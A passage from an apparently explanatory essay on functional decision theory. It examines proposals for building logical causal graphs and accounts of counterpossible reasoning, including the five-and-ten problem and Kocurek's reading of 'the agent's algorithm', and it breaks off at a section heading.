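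This predictor is at least as accurate as the one with the bug, but a cut-and-forget agent would now take both boxes if its action node were its full output. It would take only one box if the node were the output of the part she simulated. Someone who wants FDT to one-box against any accurate predictor needs a reason to choose the second node, and the independence test doesn't provide one.

### Facts that the agent already knows

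These tests work only with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent is certain of A, then P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B), so A is independent of everything. An agent that has proved that its algorithm one-boxes and that the box is full will therefore find no dependence between the two. An ideal reasoner would be certain of every logical fact from the start, so it would find no dependence between any of them.

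Physical variables don't raise this problem in the same way, because someone who knows it rained today can still learn from records of other days how rain and the sprinkler vary together. But the output of a particular algorithm on a particular input is the same every time, so there are no other cases to look at.

Hebbar's first remedy is for the agent to recover its earlier ignorance. An agent with limited computing power must act while it is still unsure of many logical facts, so he thinks it reasonable to require the agent to have a model that gives joint probabilities for them. When the agent knows too much, it could return to a stored earlier state of this model or erase some of the arguments it has since learned. Hebbar has no specific proposal for doing this and thinks any practical method might be "janky".

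Erasing arguments requires deciding which ones. Suppose an agent knows that box B is full, and that box B is full if and only if the agent's algorithm one-boxes. If the agent erases only the fact that its algorithm one-boxes, it can immediately deduce that fact again from the other two. It also has to erase the fact that the box is full, while keeping the "if and only if" that connects them.

The agent can't tell which relations to keep from their logical form. Once it knows that 17 × 23 = 391 and that the box is full, it can prove that one holds if and only if the other does, as it can for any two true statements. This relation has the same form as the useful one, but the agent shouldn't conclude from it that the box would be empty if 17 × 23 were 392. To tell the two relations apart, the agent needs to know how it came to believe each of them, or how strongly the facts were related before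 it knew either fact. Returning to an earlier state is meant to show how strongly they were related.

### Earlier states of a logical inductor

The second remedy uses a specific kind of logical world model. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. They define a logical inductor in terms of a market:

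1. A deductive process publishes a growing, finite list of proved statements each day, like a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a database.
2. The market sets a price each day for a share in each statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.
3. Traders follow strategies for buying and selling these shares. A strategy can depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in what the trader buys.
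4. The market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, without the time needed growing explosively) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

One simple trader buys whichever is cheaper, a statement or its double negation, and sells the other. If the two prices kept differing, this trader would profit without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to make them agree. Other traders exploit subtler patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor by combining more and more traders each day and looking for prices at which the combined trader would not buy or sell anything.

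A logical inductor often assigns reasonable probabilities to statements long before a proof is found. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7. It can also learn that "this program will print 0" and "this program will print 1" exclude each other before anyone runs the program.

Such a model includes a record of earlier states of ignorance. Hebbar suggests using the inductor's time steps to return to a day when the agent did not yet know a value. The agent could then compare that day's price of "A and B" with the product of the prices of A and B.

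The choice of day matters. Suppose A says that a certain program prints 1, and B says that a longer program, which runs the first one as a step, also prints 1. The prices might develop as follows:

| Day | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A) × P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inductor considers either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Before it learns of the connection | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After it learns of the connection | 50% | 50% | 48% | 25% |
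| After it proves both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the third row shows that A and B are related, and some pairs of facts may have no such row. If running the first program takes a second and understanding how the second program uses it takes a week, the inductor may learn A's value long before it learns the connection. A graph with many facts makes this harder, because a single day has to fall before the inductor has learned any of the values but after it has learned all the relations. Hebbar's proposal doesn't include a rule for choosing that day.

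The first row reflects how Garrabrant and colleagues build their inductor, which gives a nonzero probability to only finitely many statements on any day. *Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a LessWrong post, compares this to a lookup table that grows daily. It suggests a "query mode" instead, which represents the inductor's beliefs as an algorithm that its future self can query. An earlier state could then give a probability for statements that were never in its table. One would still have to limit how long the algorithm runs on each question, because with enough time it would work out the answer.

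Another idea is to keep the inductor ignorant by withholding theorems from it. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build an updateless decision theory this way. It failed because ignorance about which logical theory holds is not the same as ignorance about what computations output. The operator needs ignorance about outputs, since the action node is the output of a computation.

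Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees apply only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may be somewhat inconsistent, so a small gap between P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B) might be an error rather than evidence that A and B are related. They also have no guarantee that probabilities conditional on a claim are reasonable if the claim later turns out to be false. The do-operator relies on such probabilities whenever the agent evaluates an option it won't choose.

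### Facts whose proofs overlap

Hebbar's third remedy, which doesn't require ignorance, comes from a way of finding causal connections between single objects, without repeated cases to count. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) illustrates the idea with T-shirts. If two companies sell shirts with the same sophisticated pattern, nobody would believe the designers came up with it independently.

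The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(X), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If each shirt's pattern takes 5,000 bits to describe and one description serves for both, the patterns share about 5,000 bits. If the patterns have nothing in common, describing both takes about 10,000 bits and they share none.

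A long match between two strings isn't enough to show that they are causally connected. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who are each told to write down 1,000 binary digits and produce the same string. The two seem to have colluded until someone notices that the digits are those of π. A short program can print these digits, so the strings share very little information, and both people could easily have thought of them independently.

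Hebbar adapts this measure to logical facts by replacing programs with proofs. Two facts are related if their shortest proofs share structure or, more loosely, if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. One can measure the overlap by adding the lengths of the two shortest proofs and subtracting the length of the shortest proof of both facts together.

Suppose theorems A and B both depend on a lemma that takes 80 lines to prove. Given the lemma, proving A takes another 10 lines and proving B takes another 15.

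| | Proof of A | Proof of B | Proof of both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the axioms | 90 lines | 95 lines | 105 lines | 80 lines |
| Taking the lemma as given | 10 lines | 15 lines | 25 lines | 0 lines |

The theorems are dependent, and become independent given the lemma. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so would a chain through the lemma, so the table alone doesn't show that the lemma is upstream of both theorems.

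Other facts can determine the direction of a causal link, as they do with probabilities. Suppose that tracing the agent's algorithm takes 100 lines and proves that it one-boxes. Proving that the box is full takes 130 lines, 100 to trace the predictor's simulation of the algorithm and 30 to trace the rest of her program. If 20 of those 30 lines prove that her program has no bug, that proof shares 20 lines with the proof that the box is full and none with the proof that the algorithm one-boxes. By Hebbar's rule, the contents of the box are therefore not upstream of the output. This argument works even though the agent knows all three facts, which Hebbar considers the proposal's great advantage.

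The common-effect pattern is less dependable. Suppose P takes 50 lines to prove and Q takes 60, with no overlap, and R is the statement "P and Q are either both true or both false". Given R, proving P takes 50 lines, proving Q takes 51 by way of P, and proving both takes 51, so the overlap is 50 + 51 − 51 = 50 lines. P and Q are independent but become related given R, as they should if R is their common effect. But if R is instead "P and Q are both true", each follows from R in one line and the two proofs share nothing. With ordinary variables, one could also look at cases where R is false, but here there are none.

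A commenter on Hebbar's post objected that the measure can detect only positive dependence. Two statements are negatively dependent if each makes the other less likely, so that P(A and B) is less than P(A) × P(B), but overlap can't be negative. The reply was that having a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Putting the two proofs one after the other proves both statements, so a proof of both need never be longer than the separate proofs combined, apart from a few symbols to join them.

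The measure has no negative values, a limitation acknowledged in the reply, but this does little harm when drawing a graph, because an independence test only needs to detect whether there is a relation. If A makes B less likely, it makes "not B" more likely, so an agent that knows A is true and B is false can compare the proof of A with the proof of "not B".

The missing sign matters more when the agent evaluates its options. Proof lengths may show that an arrow runs from the output to the box, but they don't give the probability that the box is full if the output is "two-box", which the do-operator needs. An agent that avoids artificial ignorance when drawing its graph may still need such ignorance to fill in the probabilities.

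Another difficulty is that the shortest proof of a result may not resemble the computation that produced it. A program might add the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, while the shortest proof of its output uses a formula for the sum. A graph based on proofs would connect the result to the formula, which the program never used. Hebbar says he would want to check whether the graphs match his intuitive notion of logical causality.

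### From proofs to heuristic arguments

People are often confident of mathematical claims that nobody has proved, so Hebbar suggests measuring the overlap between heuristic arguments rather than between proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes heuristic arguments as analysing the structure of a problem to reach a best guess about a quantity.

For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If we treat the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 0.5%. But if *n* is prime, it must be odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about 1%. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 0.8%.

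Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for an algorithm that would reason in this way. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and return an estimate. It would treat parts of the expression as independent unless it was given an argument that they are connected. They list properties the estimator should have and find that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator could accept good arguments and reject spurious ones.

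In its general form, Hebbar's third remedy therefore relies on something nobody has yet defined. Moving from proofs to heuristic arguments also weakens the reply about negative dependence. Unlike a new proof, which can't undermine an earlier one, a new heuristic argument can lower an estimate, as the argument about divisibility by 3 does.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
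| Rewinding a world model | Joint probabilities from before the agent knew the facts | Which state to return to, or which arguments to erase |
| A logical inductor's earlier days | A definite record of past probabilities | Which day to use, and whether its probabilities are reliable |
| Overlap between proofs | A test that works on known facts | Probabilities for the arrows, and a match with intuitive causation |
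| Overlap between heuristic arguments | The same test for facts without proofs | A definition of a good heuristic estimator |

None of these fully answers Hebbar's question about how to forget the value of a logical fact without forgetting its relations to other facts. If the agent had a finished graph, it could erase the values and keep the arrows with their probabilities. But to build the graph, it must already have separated the relations from the values.

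### The algorithmic Markov condition and derivability

Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition is a test for a whole graph of objects, each described by a string, rather than a measure of what two objects share. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, its non-effects must not help to describe it more briefly. Equivalently, the length of the shortest description of all the objects together must equal, up to a constant, the sum of the lengths needed to describe each object from its direct causes.

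In a logical version, the shortest proof of a set of facts would consist of proving each fact from its direct logical causes. The lemma example passes this test, since 80 + 10 + 15 = 105 lines. A graph with no arrows between the three facts would predict 80 + 90 + 95 = 265 lines, so it fails.

One can't apply the original condition directly to logical facts, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. "Run this algorithm on this input" completely describes the algorithm's output, even if running it would take a billion years. Given the algorithms and their inputs, describing the outputs takes almost no further information, so the outputs share almost no information. Proof length reflects the work needed to derive a fact, which is presumably why it suits facts that are easy to specify but hard to find out.

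Like its statistical counterpart, the algorithmic condition can't distinguish between graphs that entail the same independences, because describing X and then Y from X takes as much information as describing Y and then X from Y (*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, 2021). The proofs about the agent and the box also total 130 lines in either order. Proving the output takes 100 lines and extending the proof to the box takes 30 more, while a proof about the box takes all 130 and already contains the proof about the output.

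Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a principle that favours the causal direction in which the separate parts of the model are simplest. Suppose the distribution of a measurement Y has two humps, and a switch X shifts Y up or down by a fixed amount. The principle favours X causing Y, because the shift then explains the two humps, which would be unexplained if Y caused X. Hebbar does not propose an equivalent for proofs, and relies on finding additional facts that reveal the direction.

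A more direct approach is to order logical facts by derivability. On this view, one fact is upstream of another if it is the reason the other is true. The number 17 is prime because nothing except 1 and 17 divides it, so facts about its divisors come before the fact that it is prime. To guarantee a graph without loops, the ordering should satisfy three conditions: no fact derives itself, no two facts derive each other, and if A derives B and B derives C, then A derives C.

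Derivability gives every arrow a direction and works on facts that the agent already knows. But ordinary proof doesn't satisfy the second condition, because two facts can each be used to prove the other. Euclid's lemma says that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Mathematicians can use it to prove that every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, and they can also use unique factorisation to prove the lemma. Deciding which fact explains the other requires a notion of mathematical explanation that goes beyond proof, and that notion seems to need a definition as much as logical causality does. The order in which a program carries out its steps offers some guidance for facts about its output, but there may be no single correct order for facts of pure mathematics.

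### Hebbar's full procedure

*Operationalizing FDT* combines these ideas with the do-operator and the ban on updating:

1. Construct a logical causal graph.
   - a. Write down an intuitive guess about which of the relevant logical facts cause which.
   - b. Check whether the facts have the conditional independences that the graph requires, and revise the graph until they do. If the agent's probabilities are far from 0 and 1, it can use them as they are. If some are close to 0 or 1, it should rewind its world model or measure the overlap between heuristic arguments.
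2. Evaluate each option with the cut-and-forget operator.
3. Never update on observations.

In the opaque Newcomb problem, the agent might first guess that its output causes the forecast and that the forecast causes the contents of the box. It would check, for instance, that its output gives no further information about the box once it knows the forecast. Step 2 would then lead it to take one box.

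Hebbar says a proper formalisation would eliminate step 1a and construct the graph without relying on intuition. He keeps the step because it makes the procedure closer to how he would actually analyse a decision problem. That is reasonable for a person working through an example, but it makes the result depend a good deal on the initial guess. A guess that a third fact causes both the output and the forecast might also pass the check in step 1b, if the agent can't find anything related to its output alone. In step 2, the agent would then cut the arrow from the third fact and take both boxes.

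Hebbar anticipates the complaint that independence doesn't determine a unique graph. He replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if X doesn't cause Y, one can probably find some relation that proves it. This is plausible for computations, since even a short program has many intermediate steps to compare. But his rule can't exclude a common cause, however many facts the agent checks.

He also says that the independence rules are the only part of causality he cares about, which is hard to reconcile with step 2. Two graphs can imply the same independences but have different arrows pointing into the action node. An agent that cuts those arrows may then choose differently depending on which graph it started with.

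## What it means to suppose a logical falsehood

After an agent chooses a graph, it must still set its output to values it cannot have. For example, a hitchhiker that has reached town and read its own source code may know that its algorithm returns "pay" when it sees the town. To compare paying with refusing, it must suppose that the same algorithm returns "refuse" on the same input, which is as impossible as 17 × 23 being 392.

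Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Under FDT, this hitchhiker must accept that if its algorithm returned "refuse", the driver would probably have left it in the desert. An account of counterpossibles can support FDT only if it reproduces the earlier value of −$990,000 for refusing, compared with −$10,990 for paying, when the driver is right 99% of the time.

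### Vacuous truth

On the standard account, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true at the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. To judge what would have happened if a sprinkler had been off, we consider worlds that differ from ours only as much as turning it off requires. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto et al., 2018) explains that the conditional is then vacuously true, whatever B is. So under an impossible supposition, it is true that the driver would have left the hitchhiker in the desert, and equally true that she would have driven it to town and given it a million dollars.

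Each of these outcomes would get a probability of 1 in FDT's formula, even though the probabilities of rival outcomes should add up to 1. Counting all such conditionals as false would be no better. The standard account represents an "if" clause only by the set of worlds where it is true, and that set is empty for every impossible clause. So the account can't distinguish "if the algorithm refused" from "if 17 × 23 were 392".

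Many philosophers regard this as a defect. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had succeeded, mathematicians of the time would have been surprised, but false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled.

Timothy Williamson defends the standard account against such examples. The paper *Williamson on counterpossibles* reports one of his own, in which someone answered "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" but thinks he answered "13". It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and false that he would have got it right. Williamson thinks these intuitions fail on reflection. Subtracting 12 from both sides of 5 + 7 = 13 gives 0 = 1, so someone with no right answers would also have one right answer. Whether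 or not this succeeds as an argument about English, FDT faces the same difficulty, because it needs some way to keep a supposition about one output from having consequences throughout the rest of mathematics.

### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant show how impossible suppositions can mislead an agent even in a trivial choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It chooses as follows:

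1. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5.
3. If it runs out of time without finding one, it takes the $10.

One would expect this agent to take the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

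The "if" in these statements is the material conditional of formal logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too.

A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

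Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. A hitchhiker that chose this way could prove that paying would bring an outcome worse than death in the desert, if its list of possible outcomes included one.

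The agent's rules favour the $5 because it takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof. An agent without this bias would search for any proof of what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the act with the better outcome in that proof. It would take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict, so the shortest proof in a complicated environment may be spurious.

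Making the agent uncertain doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still work conditional on its facing that problem. Another approach, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent occasionally take an act it would not otherwise choose, so that it learns from experience what each act leads to. Because the agent can't predict when it will do this, it learns only the effects of acting unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who can read its code may not foresee or care about a single random theft, but she won't hire an agent that steals routinely. Similarly, a hitchhiker that refuses to pay only at random moments would learn that refusing saves $1,000.

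A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using a logical "if" where a counterfactual "if" belongs. That seems right, but the counterfactual "if" the agent needs is a counterpossible, which still lacks a definition.

### Imagining a different algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast would change if its algorithm had a different output. People can often tell when someone is predicting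 them and take this into account, so reasonable methods for doing so must exist.

The comparison with mathematicians works for an agent that is still deliberating, because it doesn't yet know its output. But the hitchhiker that has read its code is more like a mathematician supposing that 17 × 23 is 392. People seem to manage even this. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she can still tell that she would end up with less money. Nobody has yet explained how to make a formal agent do the same.

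The agent could instead imagine having a different algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant called FDT′, which works out how well it would do with each of a list of other decision functions and imitates the best. They argue that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, *d*. For the forecast to match its act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts it as though it behaved like the substitute function. They conclude that the agent still needs to know what would happen if *d* behaved differently.

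This argument is only partly convincing, because there is a possible world in which the hitchhiker had always run a refusing function and the driver had read that function in its face. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a procedure of this kind. For each act, the agent considers a copy of itself that was built from the start to take that act automatically at the present decision, but is otherwise identical. A copy that automatically takes the $10 gets $10, so the agent doesn't need to reason about what it would get if it did something it won't do. In the hitchhiker problem, the driver would meet the copy built to refuse and probably leave it behind.

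FDT′ has more difficulty with the twin prisoner's dilemma. If it imagines replacing only its own function, it defects, like a CDT agent that intervenes on its decision rule. For the twin's act to change too, the agent has to decide to imagine replacing the twin's function as well. The agent can therefore avoid the impossible supposition by imagining a different algorithm, but it must still know which other systems to change.

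### Whatever algorithm the agent has

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek reaches a similar conclusion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) by examining the phrase "the agent's algorithm". He accepts CDT, but he grants FDT's recommendations for the sake of argument and asks whether FDT needs counterpossibles to reach them.

The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". There are eight planets, and the number of planets could have been nine, because the solar system could have formed differently. But the number eight could not have been nine. On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, the phrase picks out whatever fits it in each possible world. On the *de re* reading, it picks out the thing that actually fits it, even when we talk about other possible worlds.

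Yudkowsky and Soares use the *de re* reading. They suppose that the particular function the agent runs returns something other than its actual output, which is impossible. On the *de dicto* reading, the agent supposes that whatever algorithm it has returns "refuse". That is possible, because there are worlds where the agent has a different algorithm. Schwarz made a similar suggestion in 2018, asking why the supposition shouldn't simply be "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem".

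Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading also suits most agents better. People have little insight into how they make decisions, so they don't know which function the impossible supposition should be about. They need to allow for this uncertainty when they calculate expected utility, and the *de dicto* reading does so.

He finds that this reading preserves FDT's recommendations to take one box in Newcomb's problem, to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and to stay in Damascus in Death in Damascus. In the last problem, Death tells someone in Damascus that he will come for them tomorrow. He goes by a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. The person can spend a peaceful last evening in Damascus or make an exhausting journey to Aleppo. The more likely a CDT agent is to stay, the better fleeing looks to it, and vice versa. An FDT agent stays because the book will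 probably list the right city whichever one its algorithm selects.

In the hitchhiker problem, refusing to pay also has a value of −$990,000 on this reading, provided the agent disregards the fact that it is in town. Kocurek's reading makes the supposition possible but doesn't settle whether the agent should disregard that fact.

The impossible supposition returns for agents that satisfy a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let *d* be the function that the agent actually runs and *D* be whatever function it runs, and read the double bar as "on the supposition that". The condition is

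P(D = d ‖ D returns a) = P(D = d ‖ d returns a) = 1

An agent that meets this condition is certain that it would still run *d* if its algorithm returned *a*, and also if *d* returned *a*. With some modest further assumptions, the two readings then give the same result. Few people satisfy the condition, though someone might after years of therapy or brain scans, as might a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. Kocurek thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code, for which Yudkowsky and Soares originally meant FDT. He adds that FDT's defenders often ask what FDT recommends, as though the agent knew that it followed FDT.

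However, access to its source code is not enough for a hitchhiker to satisfy Kocurek's condition. It can know its code and still suppose that it had different code, just as someone who knows she is wearing brown shoes can suppose that she had put on black ones. To satisfy the condition, it must also hold its code fixed while supposing a different output. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this without explaining why.

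The twin prisoner's dilemma suggests one reason, though none of Kocurek's three test cases involves a twin. If an agent supposes that whatever algorithm it has returns "defect", it may imagine having a new algorithm while its twin keeps the old one, and it will then defect. It could instead suppose that whatever algorithm it shares with its twin returns "defect", which favours cooperating, but this builds the connection to its twin into the supposition. The *de re* reading supplies that connection automatically when the two run the same function.

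### Probabilities in an impossible scenario

Schwarz raises three worries about agents that do make the impossible supposition. One comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows. If FDT agents reasoned like this, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply that box B was empty, that it contained a million dollars and that it contained a round square.

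He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. Presumably a hitchhiker that supposes its algorithm returns "refuse" remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the algorithm returns "pay". In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows from a certainty is also certain, so the hitchhiker's probabilities are incoherent. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from basic constraints on preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. Joyce's proof relies on the assumption that supposing something leaves an agent's probabilities coherent.

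His remaining worry is how much else changes when an agent supposes a logical falsehood. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. He asks whether an agent that supposes FDT returns A in the first problem can assume that it still returns B′ in the second. If not, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Kocurek replies to the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's logical words from the theorist's. Intuitionists, for example, are logicians who don't accept every statement of the form "A or not A". A theorist can describe an intuitionist as less than certain of "A or not A", using the intuitionist's "not". The theorist can also consistently assign a total probability of 1 to the scenarios where A holds and those where it doesn't, using the theorist's own "not". The rules of probability apply to the theorist's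 division of the scenarios.

The hitchhiker's supposition then resembles a set of scenarios in which the algorithm returns "refuse" although the laws of arithmetic imply that it returns "pay". The driver abandons the hitchhiker in 99% of them and picks it up in the other 1%. These percentages add up to 100%, so the hitchhiker can calculate its expected loss of $990,000 in the usual way.

This seems to answer the worry about coherence, but it doesn't show why the driver should abandon the hitchhiker in 99% of the scenarios instead of 1%. It also doesn't fully restore Joyce's theorem. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires an act to be true on the supposition used to evaluate it, but an FDT agent values refusing blackmail mostly because of scenarios in which it is never blackmailed and so has nothing to refuse.

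### Three kinds of account

Kocurek lists three families of accounts that give different counterpossibles different truth values. They limit the consequences of an impossible supposition in different ways.

**Impossible-worlds accounts** still consider the most similar worlds, but they include worlds where logic or mathematics fails. The hitchhiker looks for the most similar world where its algorithm returns "refuse". In one candidate, the driver reads the refusal and drives off. In another, she still reads "pay" and gives it a ride. The second seems more like the actual world, since the hitchhiker did get a ride, but FDT requires the first to be closer. A supporter of FDT would have to explain why a match between the algorithm and the driver's judgement matters more for similarity than a match with what actually happened.

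Some accounts extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. To suppose such a fact false, one sets its node to a new value and follows the arrows to work out what else changes. The logical do-operator works this way. If the hitchhiker refuses to pay, it puts the chance of being in the desert at 99%, as FDT requires.

Contradictions don't spread in such a model, because the operator passes changes only along arrows and doesn't derive everything that the supposition implies. If no arrow runs from the hitchhiker's output to 17 × 23, the product stays at 391. The hitchhiker can even keep its knowledge of its source code. The operator cuts the arrow from the code to the output, so the altered model contains both code for a paying algorithm and an output of "refuse". The forget-only operator keeps this arrow, so an agent that knows its code gives "refuse" a probability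 of zero and can't evaluate it.

**Reinterpreting words.** If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets. One can accept this by imagining a different use of the word "planet", without imagining any change to the solar system. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat counterpossibles the same way. They pair possible worlds with interpretations of the words, take the pairs that make the "if" clause true, and check whether the rest is true as well. They show that for simple languages this yields the same logic as impossible worlds. The approach also suggests how people can know which counterpossibles are true, since people can consider other ways of using words.

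A logical falsehood can be interpreted in too many ways. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post about FDT, lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might have a single exception for those two numbers, the plus sign might stand for subtraction, "1048" might name a different number, or the digits after the equals sign might be in base 16. If no meanings change, the supposition implies that no number equals itself. The supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing is ambiguous in the same way. In the hitchhiker problem, if "refuse" in the description of the agent's output is read as "pay", then supposing that the output is "refuse" leaves the agent in town, $1,000 poorer. Kocurek accepts that only some interpretations are reasonable, that context affects which ones are, and that the problem of counterpossibles remains to that extent.

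The blog post also offers a speculative way out. Supposing that FDT returns a given output leads to contradictions unless that is its true output. One could therefore discard every option whose supposition lets one prove everything, and take the option that is left. The post expresses doubt that this will work, partly because nobody can show in general that a system is free of contradictions. The test also wouldn't help the hitchhiker choose well, because if the hitchhiker's algorithm refused to pay, the test would discard paying.

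All three approaches need further information about what depends on what. Kocurek doubts that one similarity ordering or graph suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring the most utility in typical situations. But such agents would probably have the problem with epsilon-exploration, since they would see only the results of what they actually did.

### Material conditionals and ignorance

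Others prefer to avoid impossible suppositions. Counterfactual non-realists hold that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only facts about what it does and observes. But while the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals such as "if I refuse, I will be left in the desert". It chooses the act for which it can prove the best result.

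*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a procedure of this kind. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic that some policy leads to each one, and returns the first policy for which there is such a proof. A hitchhiker who uses this procedure and faces a driver who predicts perfectly would first look for a policy that provably leads to a free ride, and would find none. The hitchhiker would then prove that paying leads to a ride that costs $1,000, and pay.

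Soares and Fallenstein explain why spurious proofs don't cause this procedure to err when it assesses its own choices. If the axioms proved that the hitchhiker does not refuse, they would also prove that refusing leads to a free ride, since anything follows from a false "if" clause. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, so it would find this second proof and refuse, contradicting the first. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove that the hitchhiker does not refuse.

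The protection disappears when the procedure assesses a different algorithm. In their example, a program always returns "Low", even though "High" would lead to a better outcome. The procedure can prove that this program never returns "Med", so it may identify "Med" as the way to get the best outcome. For a hitchhiker whose entire program is the instruction "pay", the procedure would identify refusing as the way to get a free ride. The procedure also works only when there are proofs to find, and no ordinary computer can always tell whether a proof exists.

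Material conditionals help only an agent that doesn't know what it will choose. Once the hitchhiker has read its code and knows that it pays, "if I refuse, I get a free ride" is true simply because the "if" part is false. An observer who knows more than the agent can't use the agent's conditionals to judge whether it chose well, because for the observer every conditional about the other option is true. Some non-realists would therefore replace material conditionals with conditional probabilities, and treat these as basic instead of defining them by a ratio, so that they can exist even for an act with probability zero. The agent would then need another rule for setting those probabilities.

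### Source code that depends on policy

Another proposal treats the agent's source code as dependent on its policy. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, and then turns left. Later it runs A and finds that A does turn left in that situation. If it asks what would have happened if A had turned right, it is asking about an impossible world. On this proposal, it should instead ask what would have happened if its policy had been to turn right. Its code would then have been something else, say B, and it would never have seen that its code was A.

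The hitchhiker would therefore suppose that someone had given it a refusing program. Spurious proofs are not a problem, because they start from what the actual code does, and on this supposition the hitchhiker has different code. The supposed world is consistent, but its past must also differ from the actual past, since something must have led the programmers to write different code.

Critics object that the most plausible world where the agent has different code may differ from ours in other important ways. Suppose programmers write refusing code almost only in places where drivers give everyone a free ride. When the hitchhiker supposes that it has refusing code, it becomes 99% sure that it lives in one of those places. Refusing is then worth 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$990,000) = −$9,900, which is slightly better than −$10,990 for paying. So the hitchhiker refuses, even though it has learned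 that its own driver is a good judge of character, and even though its choice has no effect on what drivers are like.

This is the smoking lesion problem again, with the programmers' circumstances in place of the lesion. The programmers' reasons are upstream of the output, so a cut-and-forget agent would leave them unchanged. Someone who adopts policy-dependent source code could give up some of that approach's consistency to hold such facts fixed. Otherwise, the agent treats its choice as evidence about everything that could have led to it, as it does under the forget-only operator.

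### Erasing and forgetting

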